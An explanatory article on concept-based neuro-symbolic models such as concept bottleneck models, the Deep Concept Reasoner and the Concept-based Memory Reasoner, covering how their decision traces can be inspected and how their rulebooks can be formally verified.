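# Human inspection and verification of the logic behind decisions in concept-based neuro-symbolic models

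## Concepts, rules and what a person can inspect

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that works in two stages. It first scores an input for a list of concepts, which are named properties that a person can recognise, such as "red light" in a street photograph or "bone spur" in an X-ray, and then uses those concepts to compute the output. If the second stage consists of explicit logical rules, researchers call the model neuro-symbolic, because it combines a neural network, which processes the raw pixels or text, with a symbolic part that reads like a formula. A radiologist who doubts the model's diagnosis can at least check which concepts it detected and how they led to that diagnosis. An ordinary neural network gives her no such concepts to check, because it computes its answer from the pixels through millions of unnamed numbers.

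### The two-part design

The standard design is the one that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues set out in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They write the whole model as

y = f(g(x))

where x is the input, g is the concept encoder (a neural network that turns x into a list of concept scores, c) and f is the task predictor, which computes the output y from c. The word "bottleneck" refers to a restriction: f receives the concept scores and nothing else, so a detail of the image can affect the output only by changing a score.

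Some systems for recognising faces and animals already worked this way in 2009, but end-to-end networks, which learn to go straight from pixels to answers, soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues revived the idea in 2020 by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty for each concept the layer gets wrong. They tested this on 36,369 knee X-ray observations, with ten clinical concepts and an arthritis grade from 0 to 3 as the output. Their best bottleneck models had a root mean square error of 0.418, against 0.441 for the ordinary network, so the restriction did not reduce accuracy, at least on that task.

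A model that predicts only from concept scores can perform much worse when the concept list leaves out something the task needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of an animal classifier that struggles with reptiles because it has no concept for scales. Concept lists are usually incomplete, and many designers respond by loosening the bottleneck. Some add a side channel, a path from the input to the output that skips the concepts. Others give each concept a vector of numbers instead of a single score. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) calls the vector version a concept embedding model. Its task predictor uses the vectors, while the score that a person reads is calculated separately from the same vectors. Espinosa Zarlenga and others call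 all of these designs "concept bottleneck models", but the narrower sense, in which the task predictor f receives only the scores, is more useful to anyone who wants to check a decision.

### One scene on the road

The running example in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) is a driving model with three concepts, "pedestrian", "red light" and "green light", and one rule: stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, otherwise go. The example simplifies a real dataset of dashcam images. For one image, the model's concept encoder outputs 0.9 for "red light", 0.2 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "green light". Such scores can be read as probabilities. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) explains that a score of 0.8 for "red" means an 80% probability that the statement "x is red" is true.

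The encoder can pass these scores to the task predictor in two ways. With hard concepts, a threshold turns each score into true or false. At a threshold of 0.5, "red light" becomes true and the other two become false, so the rule yields "stop". With soft concepts, the task predictor receives the scores themselves and must evaluate the rule on them. If the model treats the concepts as independent, the probability that the scene contains neither a pedestrian nor a red light is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92. The green light score affects neither result because the rule does not include that concept.

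Thresholding makes the record easier to read but removes the difference between a red light scored at 0.51 and one scored at 0.99, since both become "true". Soft scores keep that difference, but they can also carry information beyond what the concept's name describes, which researchers call leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites reports of leakage in hard concepts as well.

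The meaning of "soft" varies across the literature. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word for models whose two parts learn together, whereas *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) applies it to any model that passes on probabilities. Another variant passes on logits, the unbounded numbers that a network computes before converting them to values between 0 and 1. Some of the bird classifiers of Koh and colleagues work this way, so their task predictors never receive the probabilities that a person would read.

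### Concepts with labels and concepts without

The most direct way to teach the encoder to associate "red light" with red lights is to show it examples that people have labelled for each concept. The best-known dataset labelled this way is CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a collection of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. The task is to name the species, and the concepts are attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Crowdworkers who were not bird experts marked 312 of these attributes as present or absent in each photograph. Their labels were noisy, since one worker might call a belly red where another called it rufous.

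Koh and colleagues cleaned up the labels by majority vote. If more than half of the crow photographs were marked as having black wings, every crow photograph got that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species shared. Because of the vote, all photographs of a species carry the same concept labels, even when a branch hides the wing or the female looks different from the male. This matters for anyone using CUB to study inspection, because the labels describe the species and usually, but not always, match the bird in the picture.

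Given concept labels, there are three ways to train the two parts.

- In independent training the parts do not meet until the model goes into use. The encoder g learns to predict the concept labels, and f learns to predict the output from the true labels.
- In sequential training g learns first. Then f learns from the scores that g actually produces, mistakes included.
- In joint training both learn at once, by minimising task loss + λ × concept loss. The number λ sets how heavily a wrong concept counts. As λ shrinks towards zero the model turns into an ordinary network, and as λ grows it approaches the sequential version.

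On CUB, Koh and colleagues' jointly trained model misidentified the species 19.9% of the time, compared with 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential training and 17.5% for the ordinary network. All three bottleneck models got about 3% of the individual concepts wrong. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a typical attribute is present only about one time in ten, so a model that always answered "absent" would be wrong about 10% of the time. Results on CUB also vary with the experimental set-up. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 70.38% for an independent model and 69.87% for a sequential one, about six points below the 2020 results.

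*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes how the training modes trade off task accuracy and the meaning of the concepts. Joint training often gives the best task accuracy, but the concepts can drift away from their intended meanings, because a drifted concept may help with the task. Independent training ties concepts most firmly to human meanings, but it creates a mismatch, because f learns from perfect labels and then has to work with imperfect scores. Sequential training removes this mismatch and still keeps the task from reshaping the concepts.

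Concept labels are expensive, so a growing number of projects have AI models produce them. "Label-free" methods use pretrained language and vision models to propose concepts and score how well images match them. In the largest effort of this kind, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*) drew up a list of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, automatically labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them, and built a concept layer into an eight-billion-parameter language model. However, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026, *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*) point out that concepts produced by pretrained models may carry over those models' errors.

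A model can also be trained without any concept labels. The standard test of this approach is MNIST-Add, the addition of handwritten digits from the MNIST image collection. The input is a pair of images, say a handwritten 4 and a handwritten 5. The concepts are the two digits, the rule is ordinary addition, and the output is 9. In training, the model gets the images and their sum but not the individual digits. It can learn to recognize a 4 only because some readings of the images give the correct sums and others do not. A single sum is not enough to identify the digits, since ten different pairs add up to 9. Similarly, if the driving model's training images are labelled only "stop" or "go", the labels do not specify which images contain a pedestrian. A person chose the name "pedestrian" for the concept, but training rewards any scoring that leads to the correct outputs. Marconato and colleagues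 use the term reasoning shortcut for a wrong assignment of concepts that still produces correct outputs.

### Written rules and learned rules

In both examples, a person supplied the rule. This is usual in neuro-symbolic work, where the rule encodes something already known, such as arithmetic, a traffic regulation or a safety constraint, and the network only has to learn the concepts.

In most concept bottleneck models, by contrast, people supply the concept labels, and f learns from data how to combine them. How much of f a person can read depends on its form. Ragkousis and Parbhoo use decision trees because a tree is a set of questions with true-or-false answers. The bird classifiers of 2020 use a linear formula, which gives every concept a weight for every species. Anyone can read a single weight, but with 112 concepts and 200 species there are 22,400 of them. The knee model uses a small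 neural network as f, so a person can see its ten clinical concepts but not how it combines them. Debot and colleagues call such a model locally interpretable, meaning that a person can change one concept for one patient and watch the output, but cannot survey how the model would behave on every possible input.

The Concept-based Memory Reasoner learns rules that people can read. Each rule in its rulebook gives every concept one of three roles: it must be true, it must be false, or it is irrelevant. Because each rule is a conjunction, the driving rule, which applies if there is a pedestrian or a red light, would need two entries, one for each condition. A separate neural network, the rule selector, uses the raw input to select a rule, which the model then evaluates logically on the concepts. Experts can add their own rules, and the selector learns to choose among these and the learned ones.

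A person inspecting such a model can therefore see the concept scores, the rule and the result of applying it, but not the inside of the encoder. Marra and colleagues note that an explanation of this kind is faithful to the explicit symbolic computation but does not show how the network arrived at its symbols.

### Explanations fitted afterwards

Concept-based models are easily confused with methods that explain an already trained black box in terms of concepts or rules. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviews 273 studies that combine symbols with deep learning. In 79 of them, the symbols come from a network after it has been trained, for example as a decision tree that imitates the network's answers.

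Suppose an engineer trains an ordinary network to drive, then fits a probe, a small classifier that predicts "red light" from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but Madsen and colleagues note that the network may ignore the concept entirely even when the probe is perfectly accurate. Probes are also often less accurate than bottleneck models. On CUB, the probes that Koh and colleagues fitted to an ordinary network got 9% of the concepts wrong, three times the rate of the bottleneck models. Methods that rebuild the network's calculation from discovered concepts have a related problem. Kůr and colleagues observe that the explanation then describes the rebuilt version, whose predictions may differ from the original's.

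A post-hoc concept bottleneck model keeps a trained network frozen, adds a concept layer on top and trains a new classifier on the concept scores. Despite its name, this borderline design is a concept-based model, because the new classifier computes the output from the concepts. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) cautions that good accuracy on the task is not evidence that the added layer captures the concepts it is labelled with.

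In the opposite case, a model looks rule-based but is not. The semantic loss penalises a network during training whenever its concepts and outputs break a given rule. Marconato and colleagues explain that after training, the network predicts "stop" or "go" directly, without using the rule. An engineer who reads the rule can therefore see what the network was trained to follow, but not how it calculated a particular decision.

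### The argument for inspection

Now let the driving model stop at a junction. An engineer opens the record and finds "red light: 0.9", the rule "stop if pedestrian or red light", and the output "stop". Everything fits. Whether she has thereby verified the decision depends on four premises, and none of them follows from the others. Inspection verifies a decision if:

1. The displayed rule and concepts produced the output. The car stopped because the model applied this rule to these scores, with no other route from the image to the brakes. Madsen and colleagues make a similar demand under the name "nativeness": the variables in an explanation must be part of the computation that yields the output.
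2. The concepts mean what their names say and hold of this input. The score called "red light" has to track red lights in general, and there has to be a red light in this particular image.
3. The rule is right for its purpose. A model can follow its rule perfectly and still do the wrong thing, because, as Marra and colleagues stress, a formal guarantee covers what the user wants only if the specification captures it. The rule above makes no exception for emergencies, in which a driver might have good reason to pass a red light on an empty crossing.
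4. A person can check all this and act on it, for instance by correcting a wrong concept and having the model recompute the output. With three concepts that takes a moment. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, write of models with hundreds, whose users will in practice look at the few that seem relevant.

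## Following one decision from concepts to output

A decision trace records the concept scores behind one output of a concept-based model, the rule the model applied to them and the result of evaluating that rule. The engineer's record of the stop at the junction is an example, and anyone can follow it in a few seconds. How much they learn from it depends on where the rule came from, which varies considerably between designs.

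### A new rule for every input

The Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), which Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues introduced in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023), generates a new rule for each input. It represents each concept with a score and a vector of numbers. One small neural network takes the vector and outputs the concept's role, which is 1 if the rule requires the concept to be true and 0 if it requires it to be false. A second takes the same vector and outputs the concept's relevance, which is 0 if the rule leaves the concept out. The model then evaluates the rule using only the scores.

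Barbiero and colleagues illustrate this with a banana. The concepts "soft", "round" and "yellow" have scores of 1, 0 and 1. The networks output the roles 0, 0, 1 and the relevances 0, 1, 1, which together make the rule "banana if not round and yellow". The object is yellow and not round, so the output is 1. Softness has a relevance of 0 because bananas can be soft or hard.

The rule is fuzzy, meaning that a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. In DCR, "and" takes the lowest of the degrees it joins, so the output is

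y = min over all concepts i of max(1 − rᵢ, tᵢ)

where rᵢ is the relevance of concept i and tᵢ is the degree to which the concept fits its role. A concept with zero relevance contributes a 1, which cannot pull the minimum down. Suppose that for the junction image the networks generate "stop if red light and not green light". "Red light" holds to degree 0.9 and "not green light" to degree 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the output is 0.9 and the car stops.

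Many other rules would also have stopped the car. "Stop if not pedestrian" gives 0.8. It is absurd as a traffic rule, but it is true of this image and yields the right output. Debot and Marra, in *Integrating Local and Global Interpretability for Deep Concept-Based Reasoning Models*, point out that DCR can choose among such rules on every input, and that training for correct outputs does not favour the sensible one. A setting called the temperature, which controls how many concepts enter a rule, influences which rule DCR chooses. They varied it on the task of adding two handwritten digits. At a temperature of 10, DCR's rules for the sum 3 were the four correct pairs of digits. At 0.1, they included "the sum is 3 if the first digit is not 7". DCR's accuracy hardly changed between settings, so finding the bad rules requires a person to read them and to know already what a good rule looks like.

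### A rule selected from a rulebook

The Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR) takes most of that freedom away, because it can only use rules that are already in its rulebook. For each input the rule selector spreads a probability over the rules, and the model adds up the rules that hold, weighted by that probability:

P(y) = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + …

Here wⱼ is the selector's probability for rule j, and tⱼ is 1 if all of that rule's conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

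Suppose the rulebook for "stop" has two rules, "stop if red light" and "stop if pedestrian", and the selector gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The full trace below uses hard concepts, as Debot and colleagues did in their experiments on CMR.

| Link | Record for this image | What an expert checks |
|---|---|---|
| Concept scores | Red light 0.9, pedestrian 0.2, green light 0.1 | Does the image show a red light, and does it apply to this lane? Has the encoder missed a pedestrian? |
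| Threshold at 0.5 | Red light true, pedestrian false, green light false | Was any score close to 0.5? |
| Rule selection | "Stop if red light" 0.95, "stop if pedestrian" 0.05 | Does the main rule suit this scene? How much weight went elsewhere? |
| Rule evaluation | The red light rule holds, the pedestrian rule does not | Does the result follow from the concepts? |
| Output | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so stop | Is the sum right, and is this what the car did? |

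Evaluating the rule is the easiest step to check and the least likely to be wrong, since a computer rarely miscalculates a conjunction. Checking the concept scores and the rule selection, both produced by neural networks, requires an expert.

In CMR, unlike in an ordinary rulebook, a rule whose conditions hold does not settle the decision by itself, because the output also depends on the selector's weights. If the selector had given the red light rule a weight of 0.4 and the pedestrian rule 0.6, the output would have been 0.4 and the car would have driven on, even with "red light: true" in the trace and "stop if red light" in the rulebook. A display that shows only the top rule hides the fact that the red light rule also held but was outweighed.

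The rules a model learns depend partly on how many the designer allows. Debot and Marra give an example with two concepts, "red light" and "cloudy", in which the car should stop at red whatever the weather. With one rule, CMR learns "stop if red light", but with two it learns "stop if red light and cloudy" and "stop if red light and not cloudy". This happens because training rewards a rule for resembling the concepts of the inputs it covers. A concept becomes irrelevant to a rule only when that rule has to cover inputs that differ in the concept. So when an expert finds the weather in the rule behind a braking decision, it may be there because the designer allowed too many rules, not because the weather affects whether the car brakes.

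### Chains of rules

Neither kind of trace explains why the score for "pedestrian" was 0.2. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) uses rules to predict concepts as well as the output. In this hierarchical version of CMR, the encoder predicts only some of the concepts, called source concepts, from the input. Every other concept has its own small set of rules, written in terms of other concepts, and the model selects and evaluates these the same way it does the rules for the output. Along with the rules, the model learns an ordering of the concepts that prevents circular definitions.

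The trace then becomes a chain. Their paper mentions the concepts "pedestrian present" and "danger in front" and the output "press brakes", which suggest two rules:

- danger ahead if pedestrian
- stop if danger ahead

Now let the light be green, and let a child be crossing at dusk. The encoder gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.45.

1. Pedestrian: 0.45, which is below 0.5, so false.
2. Danger ahead if pedestrian: false.
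3. Stop if danger ahead: false.
4. Output: go.

Every step follows from the one before, so someone who checks only the logic will approve this trace, even though the car does not brake. Because of the threshold, nothing in steps 2 to 4 shows that the model was close to the opposite answer. The error can also spread less visibly, because the value of "pedestrian" feeds the selector that picks the rule for "danger ahead". A wrong value can therefore change both which rule the model applies and what that rule yields.

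An expert should therefore read a chain from its source and compare each concept with the image to find the first one that is wrong. The extra link gives the expert a second chance to notice the mistake, for example when "Danger ahead: false" appears next to a picture of a child in the road.

The intermediate steps in the chain are inferences rather than observations. From small photographs of animals and vehicles, the model learned the rule "hooves if long neck", so a trace could list hooves for a horse whose feet are outside the frame. Debot and colleagues stress that the chain describes how the model predicts one concept from another, not what causes what in the world. The rule can accurately describe the computation even if it is a poor reason to believe that the animal has hooves.

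### What "and" means for a score of 0.6

Hard concepts at least make the logic unambiguous. With soft concepts, the reader also has to know how the model computes "and". Suppose the rule is "slow down if wet road and bend ahead", and both concepts have a value of 0.6. Multiplying the values gives 0.36, while taking the minimum gives 0.6. If the car slows down at anything above 0.5, it slows down if the model takes the minimum but not if it multiplies.

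Both operators are reasonable. Multiplication gives the right probability if the concepts are independent. If they are not, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. The minimum gives 0.6, which is right when the two concepts always occur together. Multiplication also gives long rules low scores even when every condition is likely. Twenty conditions that each hold with a probability of 0.96 have a product of 0.44, while their minimum is 0.96. Each of CMR's rules for adding two digits has twenty conditions, two for the digits that are present and eighteen for those that are absent.

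DCR computes "and" as the minimum, so the condition with the lowest degree fixes the result, and the others could change considerably without affecting it. CMR's formula for soft concepts multiplies the degrees, as does the rule evaluation in the hierarchical version. However, the hierarchical model applies a threshold of 0.5 before it passes a concept on, as CMR did in its experiments, so both concepts in the example become 1 and their product is 1. The same two scores therefore give three different values for "and", so a trace is incomplete unless it states its operator and thresholds, even if its rule is easy to read.

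### How good the rules are

Learned rules are easiest to check on a task for which people already know the correct rules. Barbiero and colleagues trained DCR on digit addition without labels for the individual digits. It reached 97.4% accuracy, compared with 97.2% to 98.0% for four systems that were given the rules of addition in advance. The rules DCR generated for 10,000 training examples consisted of correct rules for all 100 pairs of digits and one wrong rule, 3 + 6 = 8, which it used once. Because DCR had no names for its concepts, the researchers had to work out which concept stood for which digit before they could read the rules as arithmetic.

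CMR, which did have concept labels, recovered every correct rule in every run on two tasks. The first was digit addition. The second was classifying red or green digits as odd or even, where CMR learned to treat colour as irrelevant.

People can also use such traces to locate mistakes. Barbiero and colleagues read DCR's rules for the examples it got wrong on two artificial datasets. In one case, the concepts and the rule were right but the dataset label was wrong. In the others, they traced the error to wrongly predicted concepts.

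Outside such tasks, nobody has the correct rules to compare with, and the evidence is weaker. Debot and colleagues trained CMR to classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative, read the rules, and judged them meaningful. Some are, but one rule for "positive" requires that the food is bad, the service is not good, and nothing is known about the noise. Any review that satisfies one particular rule for "negative" also satisfies this rule. It is hard to see what a reader could learn from a trace in which a review is classified as positive because the food was bad.

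A model with readable rules may also be less accurate than one without. Debot and colleagues compared CMR with DCR, a bottleneck model that uses a decision tree, and an ordinary network without concepts (a black box). All figures are percentages. The figures for bird species are areas under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 50.

| Task | CMR | DCR | Decision tree | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
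| Digit addition | 97.25 | 90.70 | 96.73 | 83.26 |
| Digit addition, no concepts for 0 and 1 | 94.65 | 92.24 | 77.63 | 83.26 |
| Odd or even coloured digit | 99.12 | 98.99 | 99.44 | 99.19 |
| Attributes of celebrity faces | 63.17 | 35.65 | 49.60 | 65.33 |
| Bird species (ten of the 200) | 60.07 | 50.00 | 51.83 | 64.07 |
| Restaurant reviews | 85.14 | 67.30 | 83.15 | 88.67 |

CMR's large win over the black box on digit addition is not very impressive, because the black box had no digit labels to learn from and its results varied widely over its three runs, with a standard error of 8.71 points. The results on faces, birds and reviews are more informative. On these, CMR is two to four points behind the black box and ahead of both other readable models, by a wide margin on the faces. That is a modest loss in exchange for rules that a person can read, at least if the rules are good.

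In the comparison with CMR, DCR scored 90.70 on digit addition, well below the 97.4 reported in its own paper, but the set-ups were different. Debot and Marra note that the comparison applied a threshold to the concepts before the task predictor used them, to prevent leakage, and that CMR's training method happens to suit this task.

### Rules extracted afterwards, and rules from language models

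In all these models, the rule takes part in computing the output. Logic Explained Networks, a design by Ciravegna and colleagues, instead use a neural network to compute the output from the concepts. A separate procedure then extracts a logical formula that describes what the network has learned. Like other explanations fitted afterwards, the formula may disagree with the network. The user has to measure its fidelity, the share of inputs on which the formula and the network give the same answer, and high fidelity does not guarantee agreement on the case under review.

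DCR needs a similar small check, because printing a rule means rounding its fuzzy roles and relevances to true or false. The rounded rules that Barbiero and colleagues list disagreed with the fuzzy versions at most 0.02% of the time. They also measured how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly and the output stays the same. A reader has good reason to distrust a method that explains two nearly identical cases differently. On a task of predicting which molecules cause mutations, the ReLU version of Logic Explained Networks scored 0.995 and DCR scored 0.000, where lower is better. On another task they scored about the same, at 0.148 and 0.165. The intervals around the higher figures are very wide, so the comparison is only suggestive.

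Concept-RuleNet, by Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2025), gets its concepts and rules from pretrained models. A vision-language model, which takes images and text together, lists what it finds in a sample of training images for each class. A language model turns these descriptions into concepts (called symbols in the paper), combines up to three of them into a rule, and rates how plausible the rule is. For a new image, a vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question about each concept, and its probability of "yes" becomes the concept's score. The system takes the lowest concept score within each rule, then the highest result among the rules for each class.

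The readable trace covers only part of the decision, because the final score is a weighted sum of the rule's score and the score a black-box vision-language model gives directly. In one example, a photograph of a blood cell, the black box gave the correct type, basophil, a score of 0.48 and narrowly favored another type. The best rule for "basophil" scored 0.95. At equal weights, the total for "basophil" is 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.715. An expert who reads only the rule misses half of this calculation, including the fact that the black box favored another type.

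Adding the rules usually raised accuracy, sometimes by a lot. Accuracy rose from 41.33% to 57.33% on satellite images with one vision-language model, and from 9.54% to 47.73% on skin conditions with another. On blood cells, however, the best result in the main comparison was 19.35%, and a fluent rule about how a cell looks is of little use when the system is wrong about four times out of five. These tests used vision-language models from 2023 and 2024, which are weak by current standards, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to what the method could do today.

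An earlier system, Symbol-LLM, asked a language model to propose concepts from class names alone. For basophils, the model proposed "presence of allergic response", which fits the word but cannot be seen in a photograph of a cell. For a satellite image of dense housing, it proposed "high demand for housing". The vision-language model that verified the concepts gave such proposals high scores. Sinha and colleagues report that starting from real images cut invented concepts by up to half, but they also measured this with a vision-language model, so their test has some of the same weaknesses as the system it evaluates.

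### What one trace leaves out

Reading a trace is local inspection, because a trace shows only how the model treated one input. Global inspection means surveying every rule that the model could apply. DCR allows only local inspection, because it generates each rule only when an input arrives. One can pool the rules it generated on the training data, but Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that the pooled rules may not match the model's reasoning exactly. CMR allows both kinds of inspection, and because its rulebook is finite, software can check properties of the whole rulebook before anyone uses the model.

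Debot and Marra tried to combine the two in one model, which can either generate a rule or select one from a rulebook. On digit addition with 20 rules per sum, the generated and selected rules were the same in 98.86% of cases when the sum in question was the right answer, and in 74.21% when it was not. In the remaining quarter of those wrong-sum cases, the reason a reader gets depends on whether the model generated the rule or selected it.

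A trace also does not show why the model selected one rule over another. In the version of digit addition without concepts for 0 and 1, if one image shows a 3 and the other shows none of the digits from 2 to 9, the sum could be 3 or 4, and the concepts do not determine which. CMR learned the same condition for both sums: "a 3, and no other listed digit". The selector, which has access to the images, picks the rule that gives the right answer. The trace then reads "the sum is 4 because there is a 3" and omits the deciding fact, that the other digit is a 1. A selector with this much influence could in principle bypass the rules.

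Finally, CMR gives reasons only for positive outputs. The training that makes rules resemble their inputs applies only to examples where the output should be true. For the rest, the selector can choose any rule that fails. In the restaurant model, several rules require the food to be good, bad and unknown at the same time. No review can satisfy them, so they can produce a "no" but don't explain it. Debot and colleagues list this among the limitations of their design. The driving model therefore gives a reason for "stop" but not for "go", although investigators would ask about "go" after an accident. A designer can avoid this by making "go" an output with its own rules, as the restaurant model does for "positive" and "negative". The two sets of rules can then contradict each other, so someone also has to check for contradictions.

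## Verifying a whole rule set before use

Software can search a rulebook for such contradictions. It can also check whether the rulebook satisfies a property, a logical statement about concepts and outputs such as "stop only if there is a pedestrian or a red light". The rulebook entails a property if the property is true in every case the rules allow. Verifying a rulebook means proving such entailments.

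A proof about the rulebook can cover more cases than a test, but it checks less of the model. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) points out that a test covers a finite number of inputs, whereas a proof can cover infinitely many, including inputs that nobody has collected. If the driving model stops for all of 10,000 test photographs that contain a pedestrian, its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. A proof about the rulebook has no such statistical uncertainty, but it starts from the concepts, so it does not cover the step at which the encoder may overlook a pedestrian in dark clothes, which the photographs do test.

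Expert review, in which a person reads and judges the rules, is a poor way to work out the combined effect of many rules. However, the reviewer can object to a rule that nobody had thought to test or write a property about.

### Turning a rulebook into a formula

Debot and colleagues designed CMR with verification in mind. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write each rule as a conjunction of the concepts that it requires to be true or false, leaving out the irrelevant ones.
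2. Add a variable for each rule, which is true when the rule selector picks that rule.
3. Require that exactly one of these variables is true.
4. State that the output is true exactly when the conditions of the selected rule hold.
5. Ask a checking program whether the property is true in every case in which the resulting formula is true.

Take a driving model with two rules, "stop if pedestrian" and "stop if red light". Its formula is

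(exactly one of s₁, s₂) and (stop ⇔ (s₁ and pedestrian) or (s₂ and red light))

where s₁ and s₂ stand for the selection of the first and the second rule, and ⇔ means "exactly when". The formula contains no neural network. The selector appears only as a free choice between s₁ and s₂, so whatever follows from the formula holds no matter how the selector behaves.

Two concepts and two possible selections give eight cases:

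| Pedestrian | Red light | Selector picks "stop if pedestrian" | Selector picks "stop if red light" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Go | Go |
| No | Yes | Go | Stop |
| Yes | No | Stop | Go |
| Yes | Yes | Stop | Stop |

The rulebook entails "stop only if pedestrian or red light", because the car never stops in the top row. It does not entail "if pedestrian, then stop", because in the third row, with a pedestrian and no red light, the car drives on if the selector picks the red light rule. A checker would report this case as a counterexample.

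The counterexample shows behavior that the rules allow but the model may never produce. Training rewards the selector for picking rules that give the right answer, so a well-trained selector might pick the pedestrian rule whenever there is a pedestrian. But only tests of the selector can show whether it does, and tests leave some of the uncertainty that a proof was meant to remove.

In use, CMR spreads its weight over several rules instead of picking one. With hard concepts, this does not affect the proofs, because the weighted sum is 0 if no rule holds and 1 if every rule holds, whatever the weights are. With soft concepts, a guarantee that the output will be true can fail, because the product of many scores can be low even when each score is high.

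### Guarantees against one kind of error

The same pattern applies to any rulebook of this design. "Stop only if X" holds when each rule's conditions guarantee X on their own. "If X, then stop" holds only when X satisfies the conditions of every rule, since the selector may pick any of them. The driving rulebook entails "if there is a pedestrian and a red light, then stop", but it does not guarantee that the car stops for a pedestrian when the light is green.

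Learned rules for one output usually describe different situations, so often no single case can satisfy them all. In digit addition, for example, a CMR rulebook with all the correct rules entails that whenever the model predicts a sum of 3, the two digits add up to 3. But it does not entail that the model will predict 3 for images of 1 and 2, because the selector could pick the rule for 0 and 3, which fails on those images.

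This kind of rulebook can therefore guarantee that an output will not occur without a reason, but it can seldom guarantee that the output will occur when there is one. Debot and colleagues' example, "never predict 'apple' when 'blue' is active", is a guarantee of the first kind. For a car, the dangerous error is failing to stop, and rules for "stop" can only rule out needless stops. A designer can instead write rules for "go" and have the car stop whenever "go" is false. If every rule for "go" includes "no pedestrian", the rulebook entails "if pedestrian, do not go", and the selector cannot override it. Another option is a shield layer, which *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes as giving zero probability to outputs that may violate a constraint.

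Some rulebooks give no useful guarantees. The restaurant-review model learned a rule for "positive" that has no conditions, and another like it for "negative". A rule with no conditions always holds, so the model may call a review positive or negative whatever its concepts are. Among the other rules for "positive", one requires the food to be bad and another requires it not to be, so no review satisfies them all. An expert could read every rule and still not be able to exclude any answer for any review.

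### The properties that CMR's designers checked

Debot and colleagues checked two properties with a simple program that goes through the possible concept values one by one. For digit addition, they verified that no sum relies on two different digits in the same image. For a model of celebrity faces with twelve concepts, they verified that "bald" excludes "wavy hair". Both are consistency properties of the kind CMR can guarantee. Neither concerns safety, and Debot and colleagues leave tests on safety-critical tasks to future work.

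The second check needs an assumption that is not in the rules. The model has three rules for "wavy hair". Two of them require "not bald", but the third requires all twelve concepts to be true, including both "bald" and "blond hair". Debot and colleagues set this rule aside because nobody is bald and blond at once. That assumption is reasonable, but a checker needs it as an extra premise. Without it, the case where all twelve concepts are true is a counterexample. The encoder does not rule this out, because it scores each concept separately and could well label a balding man with fair hair as both bald and blond.

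The printed rules have other consequences that a user would want to know about. One of the rules for "black hair" does not mention baldness, so the rulebook allows a person to be both bald and black-haired. Of the three rules for "male", one is the impossible rule again and the other two require "not bald". Under the same premise as before, the rulebook therefore entails that no bald person is male. The proof is correct for the model, even though the conclusion is absurd as a claim about people. Someone who checked only the wavy hair property would have concluded that the model handles baldness sensibly.

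Debot and colleagues note that the same procedure works for the hierarchical version of CMR, and give the example of checking that "black wings" excludes both "white wings" and "pigeon". For this version, the formula needs selection variables for every concept that has rules.

Suppose a driving model of this kind has one rule for each step, "danger ahead if pedestrian" and "stop if danger ahead". The selector can pick only that rule at each step, so the rulebook entails "if pedestrian, then stop", which the earlier rulebook could not guarantee. This guarantee does not protect a child crossing at dusk whom the encoder scores at 0.45 for "pedestrian". The proof also concerns only the concept named "pedestrian", so if the encoder has attached that name to something else, the proof does not show that the model stops for pedestrians.

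### The cost of checking

Twelve true-or-false concepts have 2¹² = 4,096 possible combinations, which a computer can list in an instant. Each further concept doubles the number, so 40 concepts have about 1.1 trillion combinations, which would take nearly 13 days to list at a million per second. At that rate, listing the combinations of the 112 concepts in the bird dataset CUB would take far longer than the age of the universe.

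Practical checkers avoid the list, usually by using a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. To verify a property, one adds its negation to the rulebook's formula and runs the solver. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the rulebook entails the property. The solver gives one variable a value and works out which other values this forces. If the forced values contradict each other, it records the combination that caused the conflict, to avoid trying it again, and goes back to change an earlier choice.

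Suppose the driving model has 40 concepts but the same two rules, and the property is again "stop only if pedestrian or red light". The solver searches for a case where "stop" is true and both "pedestrian" and "red light" are false. Neither rule can hold in such a case, so "stop" must also be false, which is a contradiction. This rules out all 275 billion combinations of the other 38 concepts in one step, without the solver having to check them.

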